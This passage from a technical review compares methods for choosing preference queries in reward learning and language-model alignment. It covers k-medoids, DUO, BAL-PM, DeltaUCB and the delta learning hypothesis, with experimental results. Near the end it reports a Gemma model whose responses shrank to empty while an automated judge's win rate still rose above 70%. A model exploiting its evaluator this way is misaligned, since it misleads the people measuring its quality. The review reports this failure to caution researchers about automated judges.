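The k-medoids method divides the queries into k clusters and picks the medoid of each, which is the query with the smallest average distance to the others in its cluster. With k = 3, it would put queries 1, 2 and 3 in one cluster and select 1, 4 and 5. K-means instead represents each cluster by an average, which may not correspond to any pair of outputs the robot can produce. A variant of k-medoids considers only queries on the outer boundary of the set, which tend to be further apart.

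K-medoids doesn't use the scores after the best 200 queries are chosen, so it can leave out the most informative query. Successive elimination avoids this by repeatedly removing the less informative of the two closest remaining queries until the batch has the right size. In the example, it removes queries 2 and 3.

*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* introduced these methods, with volume removal as the score. It proves that successive elimination with batches of ten needs at most ten times as many labels as one-at-a-time selection to meet the same bound, because successive elimination always keeps the highest-scoring query. The proof ignores any benefit from the other nine labels in each batch, so it doesn't show that diversity helps.

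### Determinantal point processes

A determinantal point process is a probability distribution over subsets that makes similar items unlikely to appear together. It needs a score q for each query, here the information gain, and a similarity S for every two queries:

S_ij = exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

The similarity is 1 for identical queries and approaches 0 for distant ones, and σ determines how quickly it falls. In a simple version, the system builds a table with the entries q_i S_ij q_j. The probability of a batch is proportional to the determinant of the part of the table that belongs to its queries. For two queries, this determinant is

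q_i² q_j² (1 − S_ij²)

The determinant is large when both queries are informative and differ from each other. With σ = 2, it is 0.22 for queries 1 and 2 but 0.66 for queries 1 and 4, so the system selects queries 1 and 4 even though query 4 has a lower score.

Finding the batch with the largest determinant is again too hard to do exactly, so Biyik and colleagues start with the highest-scoring query and keep adding the one that gives the largest determinant. The resulting batch can be far worse than the best one, and the worst-case gap grows quickly with batch size. Unlike the clustering methods, this method also requires choosing σ and the relative importance of informativeness and diversity.

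The tests covered five simulated tasks, including driving, landing a spacecraft and reaching with a robot arm. Each task used 100 sets of hidden weights and raters who never made mistakes, with 60 labels per run, or 90 for the spacecraft. The determinantal method learned the weights fastest on four tasks, and successive elimination did best on the spacecraft. Simply taking the top-scoring queries came last overall. Within each task, the methods' times per query differed by less than half a second, so selecting for diversity added little computation.

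Ten people also answered 150 queries, chosen by successive elimination, for each of two tasks. About 70 answers were enough to learn safe and sensible driving, but the study included no other selection method for comparison.

### DUO: asking about what the robot does now

These robot experiments used trajectories made from random actions and a linear score, which applies the same weights to good and poor trajectories. Biyik and colleagues point out that a system can therefore learn the true weights by comparing only poor trajectories, as long as these cover the range of features.

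Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reject this approach in *DUO* for robots whose reward model is a neural network. Such a model may learn to compare two ways of falling over without learning anything useful about walking. Their system alternates between improving the reward model with new labels and using it to train the policy, the rule by which the robot chooses its actions. They argue that raters should label movements the current policy would produce, because the next policy update depends on the rewards for those movements. DUO chooses queries in three stages.

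The system selects from the robot's stored past trajectories, favoring those that the current policy would be more likely to produce. It scores each trajectory by adding up the log probabilities that the current policy gives to the actions taken. It then samples trajectories in proportion to how far their scores exceed the average, and never samples those at or below it. If four trajectories score −10, −14, −20 and −36, the average is −20, so the system picks the first 62.5% of the time, the second 37.5% and the other two never. It cuts the chosen trajectories into short segments and pairs these at random.

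An old trajectory can still qualify if the current policy would repeat it. QPA, a rival method, simply uses the most recent experience. Neither approach queries the rater about good behaviour that the robot has not yet tried.

DUO measures disagreement among three reward networks that each predict the label for a query. It discards every query on which all three favour the same segment, then ranks the rest by width, the difference between the highest and lowest predicted probability. The earlier Sudoku ensemble's predictions for A over B ranged from 20% to 94%, so DUO would keep that query and give it a width of 74 percentage points. It would discard the query comparing A with C because all three members favoured A. A also dominates C, but DUO would discard the query without checking for dominance.

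This test can also discard useful queries. A query with predictions of 55%, 80% and 99% fails because all three favor the same segment, even though they differ by up to 44 points on how strongly the rater prefers it. A query with predictions of 45%, 50% and 55% passes, although its width is only 10 points.

To choose a diverse set of queries, DUO describes each remaining query by the difference in predicted reward between its two segments at every time step. Suppose these differences are (2, 0, −1) for one query and (−1, 0, 2) for another. Both add up to 1, so the model predicts the same label probability for both, but the favoured segment gains its advantage early in the first query and late in the second. DUO therefore treats the two queries as different. It groups the sequences of differences with k-means and asks the query nearest to the centre of each cluster. It chooses the number of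 clusters by the elbow method, which stops adding clusters when another one would no longer make them much tighter.

Feng and colleagues compared DUO with five other methods on seven simulated tasks. A program answered the queries according to the true reward, which was hidden from the learner. Each result is an average of five runs.

| Task | Label budget | Result for DUO |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 200 | Best |
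| Running | 200 | Slightly behind QPA |
| Four-legged walking | 1,000 | Best, and close to training on the true reward |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 10,000 | Best |
| Opening a drawer | 4,000 | Best |
| Opening a door | 4,000 or 5,000* | Similar final success, with faster learning |
| Opening a window | 400 | Best |

*The paper gives 4,000 in a figure and 5,000 in the text.

On the door task, DUO used only about 2,760 labels, while the other methods used nearly their whole budgets. Because its batches shrink when queries are similar, DUO also spreads its labels over a longer part of training, which helps because later queries can show better movements. With a similar schedule on four-legged walking, the other methods all improved but remained behind DUO, so part of its lead under the original schedules came from timing.

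The team removed DUO's stages one at a time to measure how much each contributed. They report that every removal made the results worse and that the stages work better together, but the main text gives no numbers, so it is unclear how much of DUO's advantage comes from diversity and how much from relevance to the current policy. QPA, which also favours current behaviour but uses a simpler rule, was the strongest competing method in some tests. It also did slightly better than DUO when the simulated rater sometimes gave wrong answers.

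In the only test with a real rater, one person already familiar with the task tried to teach a four-legged robot to stand and wave its right hind leg. The robot succeeded in all ten trials after 150 queries chosen by DUO, but hardly stood up after 150 queries from PEBBLE, the method DUO builds on.

### BAL-PM: duplicate prompts

Melo and colleagues found an even simpler form of repetition in a language-model dataset, where many pairs shared the same prompt. The public dataset contains human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, with each post serving as the prompt. Their pool had about 92,000 pairs but only 14,000 different prompts, or six to seven pairs per prompt on average.

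An initial method selected pairs by information gain alone, estimated with an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model. If the ensemble was uncertain about a post, several pairs of summaries of that post could score highly. The scores did not change until the whole batch had labels, so the system kept choosing pairs from the same post. Some prompts appeared more than ten times in a batch, and only about 70% of the prompts in a typical batch were distinct. This method did no better than random selection on the Reddit data.

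Their alternative, BAL-PM, adds a term that favours prompts unlike those already chosen:

score = information gain + β × (log D − ψ(n + 1) / d)

The language model represents each prompt by an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. D is twice the distance from a prompt to its 13th-nearest neighbour, so prompts in sparse regions get a higher score. n is the number of prompts within that distance that the system has already selected, and ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. The constants β and d control the size of the effect. The term comes from a formula for estimating entropy, which here measures how widely the selected prompts are spread.

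With the paper's settings, β = 0.01 and d = 1, having n selected neighbours lowers a prompt's score by

0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

The penalty is 0.010 for the first neighbour and 0.029 in total for ten. BAL-PM updates the neighbour counts after every choice, even within a batch, because it doesn't need labels to do so. As a result, almost all of its batches contained no repeated prompt.

BAL-PM needed about 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict preferences between Reddit summaries equally well. On a smaller set of news summaries, which the system never trained on, it needed 68% fewer. The reduction on the Reddit data was similar with base models of 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters. Removing either the information gain or the entropy term made the predictions worse. Replacing information gain with the total unpredictability of the label also made them much worse, as expected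 when labellers agree only 60% to 75% of the time.

These results use real human labels, but they measure only how well the reward model predicts other labels. The team did not train a language model with it. They chose β and d by testing many values on a validation set of 33,083 labelled pairs, which they also used to decide when to stop training. The reported saving doesn't count these labels, although they outnumber the roughly 24,000 that the system selected in each run. *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* objects to diversity heuristics on similar grounds, because a team that collects its data only once can't try several settings first.

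Later papers have adopted the general approach more than they have tested this method. Melikidze and colleagues cite BAL-PM as a precedent for their uncertainty-aware reward model. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active with random selection for recent language models, but it filters pairs by the policy's uncertainty and then by the gap in predicted reward. No independent test of the 33% saving appears to have been published by October 2026.

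### What counts as a different question

The methods disagree about which queries repeat each other because they describe a query in different ways.

| Method | Description of a query | Queries it treats as similar |
|---|---|---|
| Medoids, elimination and determinants | Differences between the two outputs' features | Those with similar trade-offs |
| DUO | Differences in predicted reward over time | Those where one segment gains its advantage at the same points |
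| BAL-PM | Embedding of the prompt | Those about similar prompts |

Feature differences come closest to capturing what a label reveals about a linear score, but the ordinary distance between them can make equivalent queries look different. For a rater who never errs, trading one fact against one constraint is the same question as trading eight against eight, but the two queries are far apart. Reversing the order of a pair also makes it look like a very different query, because every difference changes sign. DUO's sequences have this ordering problem too, and a system can avoid it by putting every pair in a consistent order before comparing queries.

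Feng and colleagues described queries by their predicted rewards because robots can fail in many ways that look different but are equally bad. A method that selects for varied movements could use up its labels on these failures. But the description depends on what the reward model has already learned. If the model's predictions don't yet reflect whether a robot is dragging one leg, two queries that differ only in this respect will look the same, and DUO may drop the one that would have trained the model to distinguish them.

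BAL-PM ignores the responses when it measures diversity. Two pairs of summaries for the same post may test different preferences, one about accuracy and the other about length, but BAL-PM is less likely to choose the second pair once it has chosen the first. Conversely, a batch could contain 320 different posts whose pairs all test whether the rater prefers the longer summary.

Selecting for diversity can also make a system ask useless questions. Suppose the earlier example had a sixth query, in which one explanation has 12 more facts and 3 more constraints than the other. The answer is certain, but the query is unlike the other five. If k-medoids chose three of the six, it would select this one, query 1, and either 4 or 5. The batch would then provide 1.5 bits instead of 2. Keeping only the most informative queries before clustering prevents this, as does DUO's test for disagreement. The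 determinantal method excludes the sixth query because it multiplies by the scores, so a query with zero information gain makes the determinant zero.

BAL-PM adds its two terms, so an unusual prompt can score well even if it provides little information. If a prompt's 13th-nearest neighbour is ten times as far away as another prompt's, its score is 0.023 higher, which is almost enough to offset the effect of ten selected neighbours. Melo and colleagues warn that the method may therefore favour nonsensical prompts if the language model scatters them across the embedding space. They expect better language models to reduce the problem.

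A fixed batch size can waste labels too. If the best 200 queries contain only four distinct trade-offs, a method that must return ten queries will include near-repeats. DUO can ask fewer queries in that round and save the remaining labels until the robot has learned to do something new.

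## Does careful selection help in training language models?

When the goal is to train a chatbot, labels are worth collecting only if they improve the model. Any selection rule also has to beat the simple alternative of labeling pairs at random.

Early studies favoured careful selection. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) compared several selection rules with passive exploration, which ignores what the system still has to learn. Double Thompson sampling did best and reached high performance with far fewer queries. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) also reports savings from Thompson sampling when a model trains on labels as they arrive, but its method also changes how the system searches for responses and how the model is trained.

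Some members of the first team later worked on the larger study, in which Asghari and colleagues used fewer than 20,000 labels to match conventional training on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues expect the advantage to grow with scale, so that a million labels would match conventional training on a billion. This thousandfold reduction is an extrapolation, and only part of the measured reduction comes from the choice of pairs.

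*ActiveDPO* (2025) tested selection for direct preference optimization (DPO) on summaries of Reddit posts and long answers to questions. Its rule uses the language model's gradients, which takes more computation than random selection. Models trained on the selected pairs consistently gave responses with higher reward scores than models trained on random pairs. Another selection rule, APLP, did well with the language model Gemma but worse than random selection with Llama 2.

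### Thirty models and one label per prompt

Melikidze and colleagues compared many more rules under the same conditions. For each prompt, 30 language models from 12 families, ranging from half a billion to 671 billion parameters, each wrote a response. A selection rule picked two of the responses, and a judge labelled that pair. After every 64 prompts, the system updated the ensemble of reward models that supplies the confidence intervals.

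The judge was a large language model, Qwen 3 235B. It rated each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the response with the higher average won.

The team fine-tuned a model of 8 billion parameters with DPO on each finished dataset of about 60,000 pairs. They tested it on mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison of answers. Before fine-tuning, the model averaged 0.506 on these four tests, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a gain of 0.120 means 12 percentage points. The team also trained a new reward model on each dataset and tested it on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

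The table includes two rules that don't use confidence intervals. For "best and worst", the judge rates all 30 responses, and the highest-rated is paired with the lowest-rated. "Large and small model" always pairs a response from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters with one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. The larger model's response is assumed to be better, so this rule needs no labels.

| Rule | Mean gain after DPO | Gain on RewardBench 2 | Judge's score, chosen response | Judge's score, rejected response |
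|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | +0.046 | +0.278 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | +0.297 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| MaxMinLCB | +0.016 | +0.230 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.312 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Best and worst | +0.111 | +0.318 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| Large and small model | +0.137 | +0.100 | 4.5 | 2.9 |

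After DPO, the three rules from the dueling-bandit literature did worse than random pairs, while the four rules that select for a large difference in quality did much better. The ranking changed for reward models. Pairing a large model with a small one went from best to by far the worst, and InfoMax went from last to slightly ahead of random pairs, though its lead of 0.019 is just below the 0.02 that the team treats as significant. On three other sets of prompts, InfoMax beat random pairs twice, by 0.02 to 0.03, and lost once, by 0.05.

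AlpacaEval 2 strongly affects the DPO averages. DeltaUCB beat random pairs by 0.204 on that test, 0.081 on truthfulness and 0.016 on mathematics, but trailed them by 0.003 on following instructions. Without AlpacaEval 2, double reverse Thompson sampling would overtake pairing a large model with a small one.

### How reliable the gains are

Melikidze and colleagues repeated the DeltaUCB experiment five times. The mean gain was 0.101 after DPO and 0.282 on RewardBench 2, both lower than in the main results. The DPO gain is still more than twice the gain from random pairs, but the advantage for reward models almost disappears.

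The team doesn't state which settings the repeated runs used. In the main experiment, they tried 12 combinations of settings for each rule that uses confidence intervals, then used the same benchmarks to pick the best one for each purpose. Random selection has no such settings. Picking the best of 12 noisy results tends to overstate a rule's performance, which may explain part of the drop. With the three other sets of prompts, reward models trained on DeltaUCB's pairs beat those trained on random pairs by 0.023 to 0.039, so a small advantage is plausible.

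The team's best-known claim is that their method can match or beat the results from other datasets with one-sixth of the labels. Models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DeltaUCB or its random counterpart did better than models fine-tuned on 60,000 random pairs. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset without active selection.

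Careful selection saves labels but requires more computation. DeltaUCB needs all 30 responses to a prompt before it can choose two, so 10,000 prompts require 300,000 responses. Labelling random pairs for 60,000 prompts requires only 120,000. Selection therefore saves 50,000 labels but requires 180,000 more responses. Yan and colleagues paid people nearly 36 cents per judgement to compare search results. At that rate, 50,000 labels would cost about $18,000, so selection could easily be worthwhile with human raters. It is less attractive when the judge is a language model. Melikidze and colleagues found that a pool of only ten models, the five largest and five smallest, kept most of the benefit.

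The benefit also depends on the training algorithm. The team repeated the comparison with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO.

| Algorithm | Random pairs | DeltaUCB | Double reverse Thompson sampling | Large and small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.046 | +0.120 | +0.127 | +0.137 |
| IPO | +0.123 | +0.126 | +0.158 | +0.098 |
| SimPO | +0.166 | +0.175 | +0.181 | +0.145 |

With IPO and SimPO, random pairs did almost as well as DeltaUCB. The differences were smaller than the standard deviations between repeated runs, 0.011 for IPO and 0.015 for SimPO. Random pairs reached these results only with large datasets, so selection can still save labels. But switching from DPO to SimPO improved the result for random pairs by 0.120, more than the 0.074 that DeltaUCB added under DPO. Nearly all of the improvement from SimPO came from AlpacaEval 2.

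### Why looking for the best response can backfire

Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found good responses, as intended. The rejected responses in pairs from double Thompson sampling scored 4.58 on average, higher than the 4.52 average for the chosen responses in random pairs. Training on the double Thompson sampling pairs therefore pushed the model away from responses that would usually have won in a random pair.

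The DPO formula shows why the contrast matters. For a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, training minimises

loss = −log s(βm)

m = [log π(y⁺) − log π_ref(y⁺)] − [log π(y⁻) − log π_ref(y⁻)]

Here s is the Bradley-Terry formula from before, π is the probability that the model now gives to a response, π_ref is the probability that it gave before training, and β is a constant. The number m is positive if training has favoured the chosen response over the rejected one. Each step changes the model's parameters in the direction

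β × s(−βm) × [gradient of log π(y⁺) − gradient of log π(y⁻)]

The gradients show which changes would make each response more likely. If both responses are accurate, polite and well organised, many of these changes are the same and cancel out. The remaining changes reflect small differences between the responses, and the judge is more likely to be wrong about which is better.

InfoMax failed for a different reason. The large models nearly always got high scores, so the system's uncertainty about them soon fell. Small, older models were erratic, so their responses were the most uncertain. InfoMax therefore paired mediocre responses with each other. These pairs may have helped the reward model to judge poor responses, but they gave the language model few good responses to learn from.

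Zhao and Jun's argument for near-ties applies to a reward model that has to rank close responses correctly. It doesn't imply that near-ties make good training examples for DPO.

### The delta learning hypothesis

DeltaUCB takes its name and purpose from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even if neither is better than what the model can already produce. Imitating the chosen response would then make the model worse or at best leave it unchanged, but training it to prefer that response over an even weaker one can improve it.

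They illustrated this with an easily counted feature, the number of bold headings. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters used an average of 5.9 bold headings per response before training.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Pairs with 3 headings each | 6.1 |

The model trained to prefer three headings to two turned nearly every word into a heading, although no response in this training had more than three. It had learned to use more headings, and it went far beyond the number in the examples.

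The effect also appeared in general ability. Geng and colleagues fine-tuned Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that initially averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. For each prompt, they paired responses from two Qwen models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 1.5 billion, and always treated the larger model's response as better. After DPO on these pairs, Tülu 3 averaged 63.4. Training on the original data for this stage, which used much stronger models and about $10,000 worth of labels from GPT-4o, gave an average of 63.0. Even pairs from models with 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters raised the average to 59.3, although the better of those two models scored 11.4 points below Tülu 3.

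The hypothesis doesn't imply that the largest gap is best. To test the effect of gap size, Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models. Performance improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points on a scale from 1 to 5, then levelled off. Two datasets, which paired the largest model (72 billion parameters) with the 32- and 14-billion-parameter models, made Tülu 3 worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that training had pushed Tülu 3 away from rejected responses that were much better than its own. This would also help explain the poor results of double Thompson sampling.

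The threshold of 0.55 doesn't fit the later experiment well. Random pairs in ActiveUltraFeedback had an average gap of 0.96 but led to much smaller gains than pairs with larger gaps. The two studies used different judges and scoring methods, so their scales may not match. The 0.96 average could also come from many close pairs and a few with a very poor response.

Geng and colleagues proved that the effect can occur in a simple case, logistic regression. A student model learns to prefer the yes-or-no answers of one teacher model to those of a weaker teacher. Let α be the cosine of the angle between a model's weights and the true weights, so that a perfect model has an α of 1. With a suitable learning rate, enough dimensions and the right amount of training, the student very probably improves if

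(α_better − α_worse) × (1 − α_student²) > α_student × overlap

The overlap measures how much the difference between the teachers points towards the student's existing errors. Suppose the teachers are right 60% and 53% of the time and the student 80%, which corresponds to cosines of about 0.3, 0.1 and 0.8. The left side is then 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so the student can improve if the overlap is below 0.09. If the models have 1,000 weights and their errors are unrelated, the overlap is typically only about 0.03 in size. The student can then improve even though both teachers are far worse than it is, because the difference between them still points partly towards the truth.

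The left side grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student improves. The condition can fail if the better teacher shares more of the student's errors than the weaker one does. For example, if the student already writes answers that are too long and the better teacher writes longer answers than the weaker one, training could make the student's answers even longer.

### A useless question can be a useful example

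These results seem to conflict with MACHOP's non-domination filter. Suppose one response is more truthful, clearer and more complete than another. Almost everyone will prefer it, so the label tells us nothing about how a particular person weighs clarity against completeness. The filter would reject the pair, but training on it with DPO might still help.

Much of the conflict disappears once learning what people prefer is separated from learning to produce it. MACHOP only has to learn the preference weights, because its solver can already find the best explanation for any set of weights. A language model has to learn how to produce better responses, and it may keep giving vague answers even though everybody agrees that clear ones are better.

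At the start of DPO training, π equals π_ref, so m is zero and s(−βm) is one half for every pair. A predictable label therefore gets the same weight in the update as a surprising one. In Bayesian learning of preference weights, by contrast, a label that every candidate set of weights predicts equally well leaves the distribution over those weights unchanged.

The value of such a pair for DPO therefore comes from the two responses, not from a person's judgement of which is better. The results support this. Geng and colleagues used model size in place of labels, treating the larger model's response as the better one. This guess agreed with GPT-4o's judgement on 80.5% of pairs, and using GPT-4o's labels instead hardly changed average performance. In the experiment by Melikidze and colleagues, the rule that needed no labels led to the largest gain after DPO. So a team could keep dominated pairs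 for training and still use the filter to choose which pairs to show its raters.

But the difference in goals doesn't explain everything. A reward model has to predict preferences, which is closer to MACHOP's task, so pairs with large gaps should be poor training data for it. Yet DeltaUCB and "best and worst" did at least as well as random pairs. Pairing a large model with a small one did work badly, but Melikidze and colleagues attribute that to a lack of variety, because all the responses came from the same two models.

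Two things might explain why large gaps did not harm the other reward models. First, MACHOP is given a list of objectives and which direction is better on each, but a reward model has to learn from text what makes an answer truthful or complete. A response that is worse in every respect can help it learn this. Second, RewardBench 2 covers areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety, on which people mostly agree. A test of how well the reward model predicts one person's trade-offs might rank the rules differently.

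A large gap also doesn't imply domination, since a response can have a much higher average score and still be less helpful than its rival, for instance because it declines to guess. Melikidze and colleagues report average scores over the judge's four criteria, which don't show how many of DeltaUCB's pairs involve such a trade-off. Comparing training on pairs where one response dominates with training on pairs where neither does, at equally large gaps, would separate the effect of domination from the effect of gap size.

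Dominated pairs can distort a language model much as they distort preference weights. In the Sudoku example, ten truthful labels for A over C made a fact count six times as much as a constraint. In the headings experiment, training on a preference for three headings over two led to 81 headings. In both cases, the labels showed which direction was better but not how far to go or what to give up for it. Pairs with trade-offs could provide that information, such as an answer with many headings and a more readable one with few.

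### When random pairs do as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* tested another rule that favors large gaps and found no consistent advantage. The study used online DPO, in which the model being trained writes the responses and learns from the labels as they arrive. The rule selected the prompts for which the model's responses were least predictable, then chose the pairs of responses to those prompts with the largest gap in implicit reward, which measures how much more likely training has made a response.

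The experiments covered four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, three tasks and several judges. The main measure was the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's. Random pairs led to a higher average win rate than selected pairs in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, including all six with a judge from the GPT-5 family. With GPT-5 as the judge, the win rate was 54.7% for random pairs and 49.0% for selected ones, so selection left the model no better than before. A round of selection and training took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs.

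The team suggests that modern models have learned so much in pretraining that they need only a little steering, for which a random sample of their own responses is enough. Melikidze and colleagues ran double reverse Thompson sampling with different pools of models, and their results point to another explanation, which is that the responses lack variety.

| Models in the pool | Mean gain after DPO |
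|---|---|
| All 30 | +0.112 |
| 15 largest | +0.017 |
| 15 smallest | +0.073 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | +0.090 |

With only the largest models, selection led to a smaller gain than choosing random pairs from the full pool. A rule that favors large gaps can't help much if all the responses are about equally good, which is more likely when they come from a single model. The implicit reward may have added to the problem because it is zero for every response before training begins, so at first it can't be used to tell large gaps from small ones.

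The study's results are too erratic to show that selecting pairs prevents a model's general abilities from collapsing. In some cases, selection seemed to protect them. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained on random pairs to avoid harmful answers, its average benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, but it hardly changed with selected pairs. On a different task, however, a Llama model lost 9.4 points with selected pairs and gained 1.1 with random ones. Each average covers three runs, and its large standard deviation suggests that one run collapsed while the others did not.

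One of the collapses also shows the danger of relying on an automated judge. Gemma's responses became shorter during training until all 16 in a sample were empty, yet its win rate rose above 70%. The failure was visible in benchmarks of general ability.

### From automated judges to people

*Random Is Hard to Beat* and the study by Melikidze and colleagues both used automated judges, so it is uncertain how well their rankings of the rules would hold for human raters. Melikidze and colleagues found that their judge's scores agreed with human preferences on AlpacaEval 62.7% of the time. If the disagreements are mostly about close pairs, the results for DeltaUCB should hold better for human raters than those for rules that choose two strong responses. The team hasn't tested this, but they suggest adding an interface to collect human labels.

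The earlier evidence from people doesn't show whether careful selection helps in training language models, because neither BAL-PM nor USERALIGN trained one on its labels. BAL-PM reduced the number of human labels needed to predict preferences, and USERALIGN reduced the number of questions needed to find an existing response that suited the user. Both used labels to learn what people prefer, which is what their selection rules were designed for.
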